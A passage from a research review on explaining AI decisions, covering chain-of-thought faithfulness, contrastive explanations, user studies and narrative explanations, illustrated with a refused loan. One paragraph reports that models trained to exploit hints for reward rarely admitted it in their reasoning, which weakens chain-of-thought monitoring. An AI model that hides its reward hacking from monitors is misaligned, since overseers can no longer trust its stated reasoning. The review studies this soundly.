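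Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. Instructing them to look for hints and report them raised the rate to 100%, but their accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points and they followed the misleading hints more often. They also apparently reported a hint in 68.2% of 220 trials that contained none. That figure may be too high, because Mehta's program detected reports by searching for words such as "hint" and "metadata", so it might have counted a statement that the question contained no hints.

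### How the judge changes the result

The method used to decide whether a chain of thought acknowledges a hint can affect the results more than the choice of model. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The first searched for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second used the same patterns, then passed every case without a match to a panel of three language models. The third was a single language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer or was only mentioned in passing. This third classifier was the strictest, and it produced the rates from *Lie to Me* given above.

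| Model | Text patterns | Patterns and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4% | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| All twelve models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

The patterns and panel rank Qwen3.5-27B as the most faithful of the twelve models and OLMo-3.1-32B as ninth, while Claude ranks them seventh and third. DeepSeek-R1 scores between 74.8% and 94.8% here, compared with 39% in Chen and colleagues' study, although that study also used different prompts and another version of the model.

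The classifiers disagreed most about hints that appeal to someone's opinion. The panel method and Claude agreed in 56.5% of those cases, hardly more than the 53.7% expected by chance given how often each found an acknowledgement. Only the panel method found one in 883 cases, and only Claude did in 2. For hints about how the answer would be graded, they agreed 80.8% of the time.

So most of the disagreement about opinion hints is systematic, because one method checks whether the text mentions the hint and the other checks whether the text presents it as a reason. A lender can likewise mention in a letter that it consulted the applicant's postcode without admitting that the postcode decided her case. She needs the admission if she wants to contest the refusal, but the mention alone might be useful to a regulator looking for suspicious inputs. Young recommends that researchers report results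 from several classifiers, and doesn't claim that any of them is correct.

### Which written steps make a difference

Even the strict judge reads only the text, so it can assess how a reason is presented but not whether the model depended on it. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured dependence directly. They stopped a model's reasoning just before a given step, let it continue afresh 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. Then they did the same from just after the step. The difference is the step's *advantage*:

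A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here *s* is the text so far and *a* is the next step. V(s) is the chance that the model reaches the original answer from *s*, and Q(s, a) is that chance once the model has also written *a*. Du and colleagues call a step consequential if they are at least 95% confident that it changes this chance by more than 10 percentage points.

In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made a mistake in the setup, and later that it might have made a mistake in the coordinates of point A. The first remark changed nothing. The second, which looks no more important, raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to about 94% because it led the model to find a sign error. Language models acting as judges picked out consequential steps better than a simple baseline, but fell well short of the best score possible given the measurement noise. Training a judge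 for the task helped a lot with reasoning that led to wrong answers, but much less with reasoning that led to right ones.

A step can have a low advantage even if it affects the answer. If a model assessing the loan applicant writes "her income is low" at the same point in nearly every run, nearly all the runs that start just before that sentence will contain it too. Its advantage will then be close to zero, even if the refusal depends on it. The measure finds points where the reasoning could have gone another way, which aren't quite the same as the reasons for the answer.

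*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal features active when five models answered directly with those active when they answered after a chain of thought. Removing the features common to both lowered the probability of the direct answer, while removing the same number of other active features had almost no effect. The two ways of answering therefore appear to rely on shared concepts. In a case study, however, some concepts that mattered to the answer never appeared in the written reasoning. Similarly, the model that added 36 and 59 used one method and described another.

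### When a model has to write its reasoning down

The hint experiments may understate how faithful chains of thought can be, because a model can copy a suggested answer without any written work. Other tasks require more computation than a model can perform before writing its first word, so it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, as people do with long division. If the answer depends on those results, the text is part of how the model reached it. Du and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

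Their own measurements support this. When small Qwen3 models solved problems from AIME, a demanding mathematics competition, almost every response contained at least one consequential step. Far fewer responses did on GSM8K, a set of easier word problems that the models may also have seen in training. On easy problems, the answer is often determined before the reasoning begins, so the reasoning adds little.

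One finding from Du and colleagues seems to count against this. With extended reasoning switched on, a small model had a better-than-even chance of ending up correct from the first step in 61% of its responses, compared with 24% when it was switched off. They take this to mean that the model has effectively solved more of the problems before it starts. But the model still wrote out its reasoning in each of the resampled runs, so a high chance at the start shows only that the result was predictable, and the model may still have needed the writing to reach it.

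A chain of thought also doesn't have to be complete to be useful for oversight. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that it can be highly informative for monitoring even if it doesn't match the model's internal computation, as long as it tends to reveal the behaviour that matters for safety. He also cites a study of logical puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that pattern held generally, monitors would catch many of the most worrying influences. But it may not hold. Chen and colleagues found that models that had learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Young takes this as a sign that training which rewards only outcomes can cause a model's stated reasoning to diverge from what it does.

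This suggests the loan applicant can trust written reasoning more when the decision required working through many steps. If a model has to total her income and spending from three years of bank statements, a wrong figure in its chain of thought probably explains a wrong total. But the rule about income, debt and credit history is so simple that a model could apply it without writing anything, then give whatever justification sounded best. Even with the bank statements, the text could show the arithmetic correctly and omit that her surname had affected the result.

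### Training explanations to predict behaviour

An explanation of a decision usually implies something about other cases. If a model's explanation is that it refused an applicant only because her income was low, it should approve the same application with a high income. Researchers can test that prediction automatically, so they can also train models to pass the test.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, give a general recipe. Take a decision and its chain of thought, identify the factor that the text presents as decisive, and change that factor in the prompt. Then run the model again and compare its behaviour with what the explanation implied. A function φ scores the result as 0 if they match and −1 if they don't. Training adjusts the model's settings θ to maximise

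L(θ) + λ × (average φ)

where L is an ordinary training objective, such as giving correct answers, and λ sets how much consistency counts. In the loan case, the altered application would still fail because of the applicant's high debt and short history. The explanation would score −1, and training would push the model towards one that mentioned them.

The mismatch can disappear if the model changes its explanation to fit its decisions, or its decisions to fit its explanation. In the loan case, changing the decisions would mean approving everyone with a high income, which the lender might not want. Pres and colleagues see uses for both approaches, since a model that states a good principle but doesn't follow it could learn to do so. For hints, a more direct solution is to train the model to give the same answer with or without the hint, so that there is no influence for it to report.

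Pres and colleagues argue for a research programme, and the results so far come from other teams. They cite Turpin and colleagues, who trained models to produce more faithful chains of thought, and Damani and colleagues, who trained models to state accurately how likely they were to be right. Young cites another study in which training for consistent reasoning narrowed the gap between stated and actual reasoning. But Pres and colleagues also cite evidence that consistency training can make sycophancy worse, in models that researchers had set up for the purpose.

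Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model can become consistent by becoming evasive, since vague or overcautious answers rarely contradict each other. They would therefore combine consistency with rewards for being helpful and specific. They also acknowledge that the constraints may reduce performance on tasks that call for flexibility. They propose using language models to judge consistency, arguing that spotting a contradiction is easier than avoiding one. Young's results are a reason for caution about this proposal, because a different judge could reward different explanations.

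The test also covers only the changes that someone thinks to make. A model could learn to predict its decisions correctly when an applicant's income or debt changes, but never mention her surname, because no one varied it in training. An explanation that predicts behaviour also needn't describe how the model produced that behaviour, as Claude's account of carrying the 1 showed.

An applicant who wants to know what to change before she reapplies may not mind, because she only needs accurate predictions. A developer trying to repair the model would still have to look inside it.

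## Choosing which causes to mention

A complete explanation of a refused loan would never end. If a neural network made the decision, the explanation would have to cover every calculation it performed, the training that produced its settings, the past loans in the training data, and why the applicant earns so little. No one wants all of that, so anyone who explains the decision has to choose a few causes.

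People routinely choose which causes to mention when they explain things to each other. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) surveys more than 250 publications on how they do this, drawing on philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller thought most AI researchers were relying on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. This is risky because the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what a layperson will find useful.

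### What people expect from an explanation

Miller's main finding is that explanations are *contrastive*. People who ask why something happened want to know why it happened instead of something else (the *foil*). Explanations are also *selected*, since people rarely expect the complete cause of an event and settle for one or two causes out of a possibly infinite number. They are *social* because one person gives an explanation to another, usually in conversation, and fits it to what she thinks the other already believes.

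People who ask for an explanation often don't state the foil, the alternative they have in mind. An applicant who asks "Why did you refuse me?" may want to know why the lender didn't approve her, why it didn't offer her a smaller loan, or why it approved her neighbour and not her. Each question needs a different answer, which also depends on what she already believes. If she knows the lender turns away people on low incomes but thinks hers is high, she needs to know the lender's income cutoff.

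Miller also found that citing causes works better than citing probabilities. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that most people with her profile are refused. Even if this is true, people tend to find such generalisations unsatisfying unless they also learn what causes the pattern. But a probability can itself be a cause. If a lender refuses everyone whose estimated risk of default is above some limit, "your estimated risk is too high" is a faithful explanation, although it immediately raises the question of what made the estimate so high.

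### Four ways to pick a cause

Miller's review covers several criteria that affect which causes people select. One is *abnormality*, meaning that people tend to cite whatever was unusual. A house fire needs both oxygen and a spark, but investigators blame the faulty wiring because oxygen is always there. What counts as unusual depends on what the case is compared with. If most of a lender's customers are students, a low income and a short credit history are normal, so an applicant's high debt may stand out instead.

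Another criterion is *controllability*, or whether someone could have acted differently. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a car crash. People may say a drunk driver caused the crash, but when they imagine how things could have gone differently, they may say the victim should have driven home another way. The lender might mention the applicant's debt by this criterion too, since she can pay it off, whereas a credit history only gets longer with time.

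A cause is *necessary* if the outcome would not have happened without it, and *sufficient* if it guarantees the outcome whatever else is true. In the running example, approval requires a high income and either low debt or a long history. The applicant's low income is sufficient for a refusal but not necessary, because her high debt and short history would have led to one anyway. Her debt and short history are not necessary either, because her low income alone guarantees a refusal. For someone with a high income, high debt and a short history, the debt and the short history are each necessary for the refusal, but neither is sufficient alone. Warren and colleagues note that people cite both kinds of cause in explanations, but mostly undo necessary ones when they imagine how an outcome could have been avoided.

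So the criteria can conflict even in this simple case. A lender looking for a sufficient cause would mention income, one looking for a controllable cause would mention debt, and one looking for a single necessary cause would find none.

The criteria describe how people choose causes, and Miller calls that selection biased, so a lender shouldn't necessarily choose in the same way. If the lender mentions only the applicant's debt, because she can change it, she may pay it off, reapply and be refused again because of her income. The causes the lender mentions have to be enough to answer her question.

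### Why he got the loan and she didn't

Suppose the applicant hears that the lender approved a man as deeply in debt as she is, and she asks why. He has a high income and a long credit history. To answer, the lender compares the two files and mentions only the differences that affected the decision.

The answer leaves out debt because it is the same in both files, even though her debt and short history together were enough for a refusal. Income and history both differ, and both mattered, since she would still have been refused if she had matched him on only one of them. The answer is therefore that he has a high income and a long history.

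If she had asked about a neighbour with a high income, low debt and a short history, the answer would have been income and debt, not history. The two answers match the two smallest changes that would have got her the loan. The lender can find these changes by testing altered copies of her file, and can choose which to mention once it knows the foil.

But if she compares herself with someone who has a high income, low debt and a long history, all three facts differ, even though changing two of hers would have been enough. The comparison gives the lender no reason to mention her debt rather than her history, so the lender needs another criterion, such as which of them she can control.

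Leaving out the debt also has a drawback. An applicant who hears only "income and history" won't know that her short history matters only because she is in debt, or that she could get the loan without waiting if she paid off the debt and found a better-paid job. The lender presumably can't reveal another customer's finances anyway, so it might do better to say that anyone with high debt needs both a high income and a long history. That answers her question and explains why her history matters.

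Contrastive explanations are easy to confuse with counterfactual ones. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) defines a contrastive explanation as the difference between two outcomes, and a counterfactual explanation as a small change to the inputs that would have led to another outcome. Suppose a system recommends drug A and the doctor had drug B in mind. A contrastive explanation might be that A is less likely to interact with the patient's other medicines. A counterfactual one might be that the system would have recommended B if the patient had not been taking those medicines. When a decision has only two possible outcomes, as with the loan, the two kinds of explanation are harder to tell apart.

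### Preferences depend on the decision

If people ask contrastive questions and expect short answers, they should prefer short, contrastive explanations. Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* with 698 people in the United States. Each participant read about one of six AI decisions, such as a refused loan, a medical diagnosis or a film recommendation, and then ranked six explanations of it. The *complete* explanation listed all the factors. The *counterfactual* one described a change that would have led to a different outcome. One *contrastive* explanation compared the person with someone who got the opposite outcome, and another compared her current situation with her earlier one. The remaining two compared her with similar people who got the same outcome, one briefly and one in detail.

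Overall, participants rated the complete explanation highest on every measure, including how well it helped them understand the decision. They found the shorter explanations better at separating important information from unimportant, but this did not make up for the missing detail. For the refused loan, however, the counterfactual explanation and the comparison with a successful applicant were the most popular. For a driving app that predicted a late arrival, people liked a comparison with their usual journey about as much as the complete explanation.

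This is evidence against the idea that people always prefer contrastive explanations, but weaker evidence against a preference for selective ones. The median participant finished the survey in under twelve minutes, so even the complete explanations must have been short. They listed every factor in a made-up case, which is very different from listing every cause inside a neural network.

The participants' comments suggest other reasons for their choices. About a fifth mentioned particular factors, and some favoured an explanation because it cited a factor they already thought important, such as income. Citing such a factor makes an explanation plausible but not necessarily faithful. A few people objected to being compared with others. Eight wanted more statistics and numbers, which doesn't quite fit Miller's finding about probabilities, but eight people out of 698 are too few to support a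 conclusion.

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, studied programs that choose their actions using explicit beliefs, goals (called desires) and intentions. One of his examples is an office robot that fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. If someone asks why it fetched the card, the full answer has six parts:

- it wanted kitchen coffee;
- it had a card of its own;
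- a staff card was available;
- Ann, whose office has a coffee machine, was out;
- it preferred its own card to a colleague's;
- it preferred kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop.

If someone asks why the program fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, only two parts of the explanation remain: it had its own card, and it preferred to use that one. The other parts would have been equally true if it had borrowed a card. When the person doesn't name a foil, the program checks every possible foil and keeps any part relevant to at least one.

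In a test on 1,000 randomly generated sets of goals and plans, the contrastive answers stayed about the same length once the full answers had more than ten parts. But people didn't consistently prefer the shorter answers. Winikoff analysed 104 people's responses to six scenarios involving a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. They preferred the contrastive answer in two scenarios and the full answer in two, and had no significant preference in the other two.

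A badly chosen foil may explain some of this. In one scenario, the contrastive explanation gave the reason the robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it. It therefore left out that the pancake was ready to flip, which anyone wondering why the robot flipped it at that moment needed to know.

People who saw contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than people who saw full ones. The median scores were 3.5 versus 3.0 out of 5 for the pancake robot, and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drone. However, neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people given no explanation were more confident that the system had acted correctly than people given a full one. The contrastive explanations may simply have reduced trust less than the full ones did.

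### Explaining by purpose

Miller expected people to want the same kind of explanation from machines as they give for human behaviour, and people often explain what others do by its purpose. Gyevnar and colleagues tested this with 14 short traffic animations. They asked 54 people to explain what a blue car did, and told half of them it was self-driving. Each person gave one explanation by purpose, one by preceding causes, and one describing changes to the scene that would make the car act differently. Another 382 people then rated the explanations.

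If a car stops at a crossing, an explanation by purpose might be that it stopped to let pedestrians cross, and a counterfactual one might be that it would have kept going if nobody had been there. Raters scored explanations by purpose or preceding causes slightly higher than counterfactual ones. They also gave higher ratings the more an explanation seemed to be about the car's goals, and this predicted their ratings better than anything else the researchers measured. It made no difference whether the writer had been explaining a self-driving car or an ordinary one. Even among responses that were only supposed to describe what the car did, 38% mentioned a purpose.

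The comparison may be unfair to counterfactuals. The writers had to invent changes that would make the car do something else, and they were told that the new action didn't have to be the best one. One wrote that the car could have kept going and maybe hit the pedestrians, which does little to explain why it stopped.

A more important limit is that the writers were guessing from a video and the car's destination, without access to any system that controlled the car. A good rating therefore doesn't show that the car had the purpose they attributed to it. Purpose is also more helpful for explaining some decisions than others. "To let the pedestrians cross" explains why the car stopped at that moment, but "to avoid bad loans" would apply equally to every refusal, so it wouldn't explain why a lender refused one applicant and approved another.

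### Learning from a well-chosen foil

A person can like an explanation without learning anything from it. To find out what people learn, Buçinca and colleagues had 628 participants choose the best of seven exercises for each of a series of fictional people. Participants answered five questions alone, then fourteen more, then another five alone. On the middle fourteen, all but one group got advice from a simulated AI, which was right on ten.

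The researchers didn't ask most participants for their foil. Instead, they trained a second model on laypeople's choices to predict what a person would probably pick. The system then compared its own recommendation with that choice on each relevant dimension *c*, such as the intensity of the exercise or how well it improves flexibility:

Δ(c) = w(c) × [g(c, recommended) − g(c, foil)]

Here *g* measures how well an exercise suits the fictional person on that dimension, and *w* is the weight the system gives the dimension, based on an expert's choices. If Δ is positive, the recommended exercise is better on that dimension, and if it is negative, the foil is better. If Δ is zero, the explanation leaves the dimension out. For example, Natalie, who is 62, wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. The system recommended pilates and predicted that many people would choose resistance training.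 Its explanation was that resistance training might build more muscle, but pilates would do more for her flexibility. An ordinary explanation, which gave only the reasons for pilates, also covered its intensity and her preference for indoor group activities.

| Explanation | Correct answers in the main part | Correct answers afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast with a predicted choice | 56% | 47% |
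| Contrast with the participant's own choice | 57% | 43% |
| Contrast with a random choice | 54% | 41% |
| Reasons for the AI's choice only | 58% | 39% |
| No AI | 31% | 32% |

People who saw a contrast with the predicted choice learned significantly more than people who saw only the AI's reasons. The difference, adjusted for how well participants did at the start, was 8 percentage points, or less than half a question on the five-question final test. The contrast did not make people's decisions more accurate while they had the AI's help, and both groups followed the AI's wrong advice about equally often.

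Random foils seem to have done worse than predicted ones, although the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). This suggests that the benefit of the contrast came from more than shorter explanations or a second option. Asking participants for their own choice first gave the system the exact foil, but they didn't learn more, and they felt less competent.

How competent participants felt did not correlate with how much they had learned, so a designer who relied on users' own impressions could easily choose the wrong explanation. The test was about choosing exercises, so it shows that participants understood the task better, but not that they understood the AI better. Understanding the task is useful for a doctor who wants to improve her own judgement, but a refused applicant needs to know how the system decides.

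### Predicting what the system will do

Warren and colleagues tested how well people could predict the decisions of an app that judged whether someone had drunk too much to drive. The app based its decisions on the amount of alcohol, body weight, gender, how long the person had been drinking, and whether their stomach was full. The 127 participants first predicted the app's answer in 40 cases and saw the actual answer after each one. One group also learned what would have changed the answer, for instance that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. Another group learned a cause, such as that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. A control group saw only the answer. Then everyone predicted 40 new cases without feedback.

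Across both phases, the counterfactual group was right 63.6% of the time, the causal group 61.4% and the control group 59.0%. Guessing would have given about 50%, because half of the people in the cases were over the limit. Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups was significant. Yet the counterfactual group was much more satisfied with its explanations than the causal group was, and trusted the app more. The control group's scores were between the other two on both measures.

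Counterfactuals therefore had a clear advantage over causes in how people felt, but not in what they could predict. The counterfactual explanation also showed roughly where the limit was for John, while the causal one only repeated a number already on the screen. That could explain why people found the causal explanation so unsatisfying.

Warren and colleagues also describe an earlier study of an app that advised people with diabetes on insulin. People who received rule-based contrastive explanations felt that they understood the app better, but they predicted its advice no better than people who received no explanation.

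Participants also predicted more accurately when they had to focus on an input with two possible values (gender or a full stomach) than on one with many (weight or drinking time). They improved with practice only on the two-valued inputs, whichever explanation they had seen. This suggests that loan applicants may learn more easily from "your income is in our low band" than from an exact figure, although they also need to know where the band ends.

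These results differ from those of Gyevnar and colleagues, whose participants rated counterfactuals lower than other explanations. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people may treat a self-driving car, but not a simple app that checks a limit, as an agent with goals. The quality of the counterfactuals also differed. Warren and colleagues generated theirs by changing one input until the app's answer changed, so all of them were correct.

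### Which properties suit which task

In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) think that comparing whole explanation methods teaches researchers too little, because if LIME does best in one study and another method in the next, they don't learn why. The team therefore generated attributions with particular properties, tried them on simulated users, and checked the most promising results with real people.

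Faithfulness helped people predict a decision and spot whether the model had used a forbidden input such as gender. Robustness, which means that similar cases get similar explanations, helped people answer "what if" questions. In the loan example, "Your income is low" correctly explains the refusal, but if the applicant's income were high, the lender would still refuse her for a different reason. Someone who applied the old explanation to the new case would wrongly expect an approval. Whether a brief explanation was better depended on how much mental effort the user could put in.

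The table combines these results with those of the other five studies. "Not tested" means only that none of the six tested it.

| Property | Do people prefer it? | Does it improve understanding? | Does it improve prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | For refused loans, but not in general | Yes, for choosing exercises, with a likely foil | More than no explanation, but not clearly more than a cause |
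| Purpose | Yes, for driving | Not tested | Not tested |
| Completeness | Usually, but less for refused loans | People think so | Not tested |
| Brevity | Depends on the scenario | Not tested separately | Depends on the user's effort |
| Faithfulness | Not tested | Not tested | Yes |

No property passes all three tests for every task. Contrast comes closest, and is best supported for yes-or-no decisions like the loan. People like it there, and it helps them predict at least a little. The evidence that it improves understanding comes from a different task, and the evidence on prediction comes from counterfactuals, which are nearly the same as contrastive explanations only when there are two outcomes. Contrast works only if the explainer knows the foil or can guess it, as the pancake robot showed.

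Preference ratings can't show whether an explanation is faithful, because a false one may please an applicant as much as a true one. She might not learn it was false until she acted on it.

A selective explanation can mislead someone who is checking whether a lender discriminates. Asked about the man with the same debt, the lender could correctly cite income and history and leave out gender, because gender wasn't needed to explain the difference between those two people. As Nofshin and colleagues point out, an employee who checks for illegal inputs may want every detail, however small. An applicant deciding what to change may want only the few most important factors.

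## How narrative and dialogue affect people's decisions

Once a lender has chosen which causes to mention, it can list them, turn them into a short story, or let the applicant ask questions about them. Language models have made stories and conversations easy to produce, and some researchers want more explanations to take these forms. They may well be easier to read than a list of scores, but many people who read explanations have to make a decision, and most experiments have found that explanations don't make those decisions more accurate.

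### From "how did it decide?" to "why does this make sense?"

*Explanatory AI* is a design approach that aims to help users understand a decision rather than to expose the algorithm. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2025) set it out in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, which a journal accepted in September 2026. Their opening example is a system that recommends changing a patient's dose. SHAP might attach a score of +0.15 to kidney function, +0.12 to age and −0.08 to blood pressure. These scores show how the algorithm decided, which matters to a developer or an auditor. A nurse who has to give the drug wants to know why the new dose makes sense for this patient, and the scores don't contain that medical knowledge. MYCIN's tetracycline rule also lacked its medical reason, but a language model could easily supply one.

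Meske and colleagues define Explanatory AI by its purpose rather than its technology, so a chatbot that produces fluent explanations doesn't automatically qualify. An Explanatory AI system can translate another system's output for the user, or teach a subject such as wound care with no AI decision involved. It is meant to complement existing methods. For example, a loan officer might keep attribution scores for the auditor and give the applicant a narrative.

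Meske and colleagues describe five dimensions on which the approach differs from typical explainable AI, and derive two design principles from each.

| Dimension | Typical explainable AI | Explanatory AI | Design principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Shows how the model reached its output | Helps the user make sense of it | Offer separate modes for acting and learning; use the profession's own reasoning |
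| Communication | Fixed charts and scores | Narrative and conversation | Tell a coherent story; allow follow-up questions |
| Epistemic stance | Fidelity to the algorithm | Plausibility in context, within the limits of fidelity and truth | Ground explanations in domain knowledge; check more strictly when stakes are higher |
| Adaptivity | The same output for everyone | Output fitted to expertise, language and disability | Adapt to the user; offer text, speech and images |
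| Cognitive design | Everything at once | A little at a time | Reveal detail on request; put what matters for the decision first |

Five interface mock-ups illustrate the principles. A wound-care assistant has buttons labelled "Help me now" and "Teach me why". A medication checker explains how two drugs together increase the risk of bleeding, and compares its warning with a drug database and the patient's latest clotting test.

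Meske and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers already build interactive and adaptive explanations, and they call their own approach a shift in emphasis rather than a break from earlier work.

### Twelve interviews

The evidence for the principles comes from interviews with six nursing staff in German home care, whom the researchers also observed at work, and six AI experts from the researchers' professional network. The nurses wanted systems that "talk like a human being, not like a manual". On busy shifts they wanted only the main point. Some of their colleagues avoided paperwork for fear of making mistakes in German. One expert described the feeling of having "30 plots slapped down" in front of him.

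The five dimensions came from the research literature, and the team then sorted the interview material into them. They set aside anything that didn't fit and found no sixth dimension in it. Still, this procedure is better for adding detail to a framework than for testing it.

Many of the nurses' requests, such as help with wording their records and videos on how to apply a bandage, also had little to do with AI decisions. They are good evidence that care workers want support with their jobs, but weaker evidence about what they would need when a system recommends a dose. None of the nurses said they wanted to understand the algorithm, but people don't always ask for the information that would protect them. For example, a nurse may not think to ask whether the system had any data on her patient's kidneys.

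No users or outside experts have evaluated the mock-ups. Meske and colleagues say that their paper provides no evidence that Explanatory AI improves comprehension, decisions or safety.

### When a sensible account isn't the true one

"Why does this make sense?" can have a good answer even if the system reached its recommendation for a different reason. Suppose a neural network advises against tetracycline for a six-year-old because doctors on children's wards rarely prescribed it in the training data. A nurse asks why the advice makes sense, and a language model explains that tetracycline discolours young children's teeth. The explanation is true and medically sound, and it answers her question, but it isn't why the network gave the advice. From this explanation, she would expect the system to allow the drug for a sixteen-year-old, even though the system might still advise against it if he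 is also on a children's ward.

Meske and colleagues reply by separating five criteria that an explanation may have to meet:

- **Plausibility:** it makes sense to the user.
- **Fidelity:** it matches the evidence it claims to represent.
- **Truthfulness:** it is factually correct.
- **Domain validity:** it agrees with accepted professional knowledge.
- **Actionability:** it supports a responsible decision.

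The explanation about teeth is plausible, true and medically valid, but it isn't faithful. An explanation of an AI decision is faithful if the factors it presents as decisive were decisive for the model. When no AI decision is involved, the explanation has to match its sources. An explanation may leave out detail, since this makes it less complete but not less faithful, but it must never add a reason the model didn't use. As the stakes rise, designers must include more detail and check explanations more thoroughly. If the system can't verify an explanation, it should normally withhold it or mark it as unverified, and in critical settings a person should confirm it.

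This rule is sound but hard to apply, because checking an explanation against a model's decision logic requires knowing that logic. Neither attributions nor attribution graphs reliably reveal a neural network's logic. A hospital that followed the rule strictly might therefore have to withhold most of its explanations.

The rule also permits misleading omissions, such as telling the refused loan applicant only about her income. Meske and colleagues let domain experts and the organisation decide which factors an explanation must always include, so avoiding such omissions depends largely on how well they choose.

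A partial solution is to separate the two kinds of claim. The system could report that kidney function lowered the recommended dose, then add, as general medical knowledge, that failing kidneys clear the drug more slowly. The nurse could then see which statement is about the model and which is about medicine, and someone could check each against the right source.

### Measuring how far an explanation is a narrative

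Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, distinguish *descriptions*, which list the inputs that mattered, from *narratives*, which connect them into an account of why the model made its prediction. A narrative has a continuous structure, expresses causes and effects, reads fluently and uses a varied vocabulary. Cedro and Martens propose seven automatic measures of these properties.

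In their example, a 22-year-old tenant wants to borrow €3,632 for a car, and a model rates her as a good credit risk. They present the same SHAP scores as a description and as a narrative. The description lists the inputs in order of importance, with the score of each. In the narrative, the size of the loan pushes the decision towards "bad risk", her age pulls it back, and her other details add to that effect.

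The measures rely on *perplexity*, which is low when a language model finds a text easy to predict. One of them tests whether the order of the sentences matters:

continuous structure rate = (perplexity when shuffled − perplexity in order) / perplexity in order

Shuffling raises the narrative's perplexity from 15.10 to 22.89, a rate of 0.52, and the description's from 4.65 to 6.49, a rate of 0.40. The fluency measure divides the squared share of distinct word pairs by the logarithm of perplexity, so a text can't score well just by repeating itself.

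For the other five measures, Cedro and Martens add the sentences one at a time, record the perplexity after each, and fit the curve y = A·rˣ + C, where *y* is the perplexity and *x* is the number of sentences so far. A small *r* means that the text quickly becomes predictable. They get each measure by dividing *r* by the square of the share of one feature: distinct word pairs, connectives, causal phrases, distinct words or verbs.

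| Measure | Narrative | Description | More narrative if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous structure | 0.52 | 0.40 | Higher |
| Fluency and diversity | 0.31 | 0.25 | Higher |
| *r*, adjusted for distinct word pairs | 0.18 | 0.33 | Lower |
| *r*, adjusted for connectives | 16.55 | 25.10 | Lower |
| *r*, adjusted for causal phrases | 222.57 | Undefined (has none) | Lower |
| *r*, adjusted for distinct words | 0.37 | 0.80 | Lower |
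| *r*, adjusted for verbs | 13.87 | 17.58 | Lower |

On six data sets, the new measures separated explanations written from templates from those written by language models more consistently than standard text statistics did. To show how easily a text can score well on the standard statistics, Cedro and Martens wrote a meaningless explanation with lines such as "the outcome is what it is". It matched or beat the real narrative on most of those statistics. But by the same figures, it also scored about 0.31 on the new fluency measure, as high as the real narrative.

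A more serious problem is that all seven measures depend only on the text, so they can't show whether the text is faithful to the model. The narrative form may encourage unfaithful additions. In the example narrative, the model "starts by looking at" the size of the loan and then turns to the applicant's age. SHAP scores have no such order, so the language model must have invented it.

Another narrative, for nearly the same case, contains worse errors. It presents the applicant's age as lowering her risk and her rented home as raising it, although SHAP gave both features scores with the same sign. It concludes that the size of the loan tipped the prediction towards higher risk, although the model had rated her a good risk. The method that produced this text was among the three best on narrativity.

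Under Meske and colleagues' rule, neither narrative is acceptable. Cedro and Martens mention a separate framework by Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues for comparing a narrative with the attribution scores behind it. A designer would need to use something like it as well. Cedro and Martens leave it to future user studies to test whether higher narrativity goes with better understanding or more accurate decisions.

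### GPT-4o's explanations and 320 people

Some evidence suggests that narratives help people understand a model. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Martens and colleagues in which people found a narrative more convincing than SHAP output alone in 93% of cases. Their understanding of the model's reasoning also tended to improve greatly, but the narratives did not affect whether they agreed with the model's decisions.

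Marusich and colleagues tested whether narratives make decisions more accurate. They recruited 320 people online. Half judged whether various people in the United States earned more than $108,000 a year, and the other half judged whether secondary school students would pass a class. Every participant saw a table of facts about each person they judged, along with a prediction by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

One group in each half saw only the prediction. The other groups also saw an explanation written by GPT-4o in a neutral style, a persuasive style, or a "propaganda and logical fallacies style". In the propaganda version, a 28-year-old executive was "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph". Each participant made 20 decisions, rated their confidence in each, and then learned whether they had been right.

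Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four kinds of support (p = 0.44). Marusich and colleagues found no clear sign that persuasive explanations made people less accurate, although they had predicted this. The explanations also did not substantially change how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

People followed GPT-4o's advice significantly more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction. The increase for the persuasive style narrowly missed statistical significance, and the propaganda style produced no reliable increase, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. So people did not simply follow the advice more often as the explanations became more persuasive, although the researchers had expected them to.

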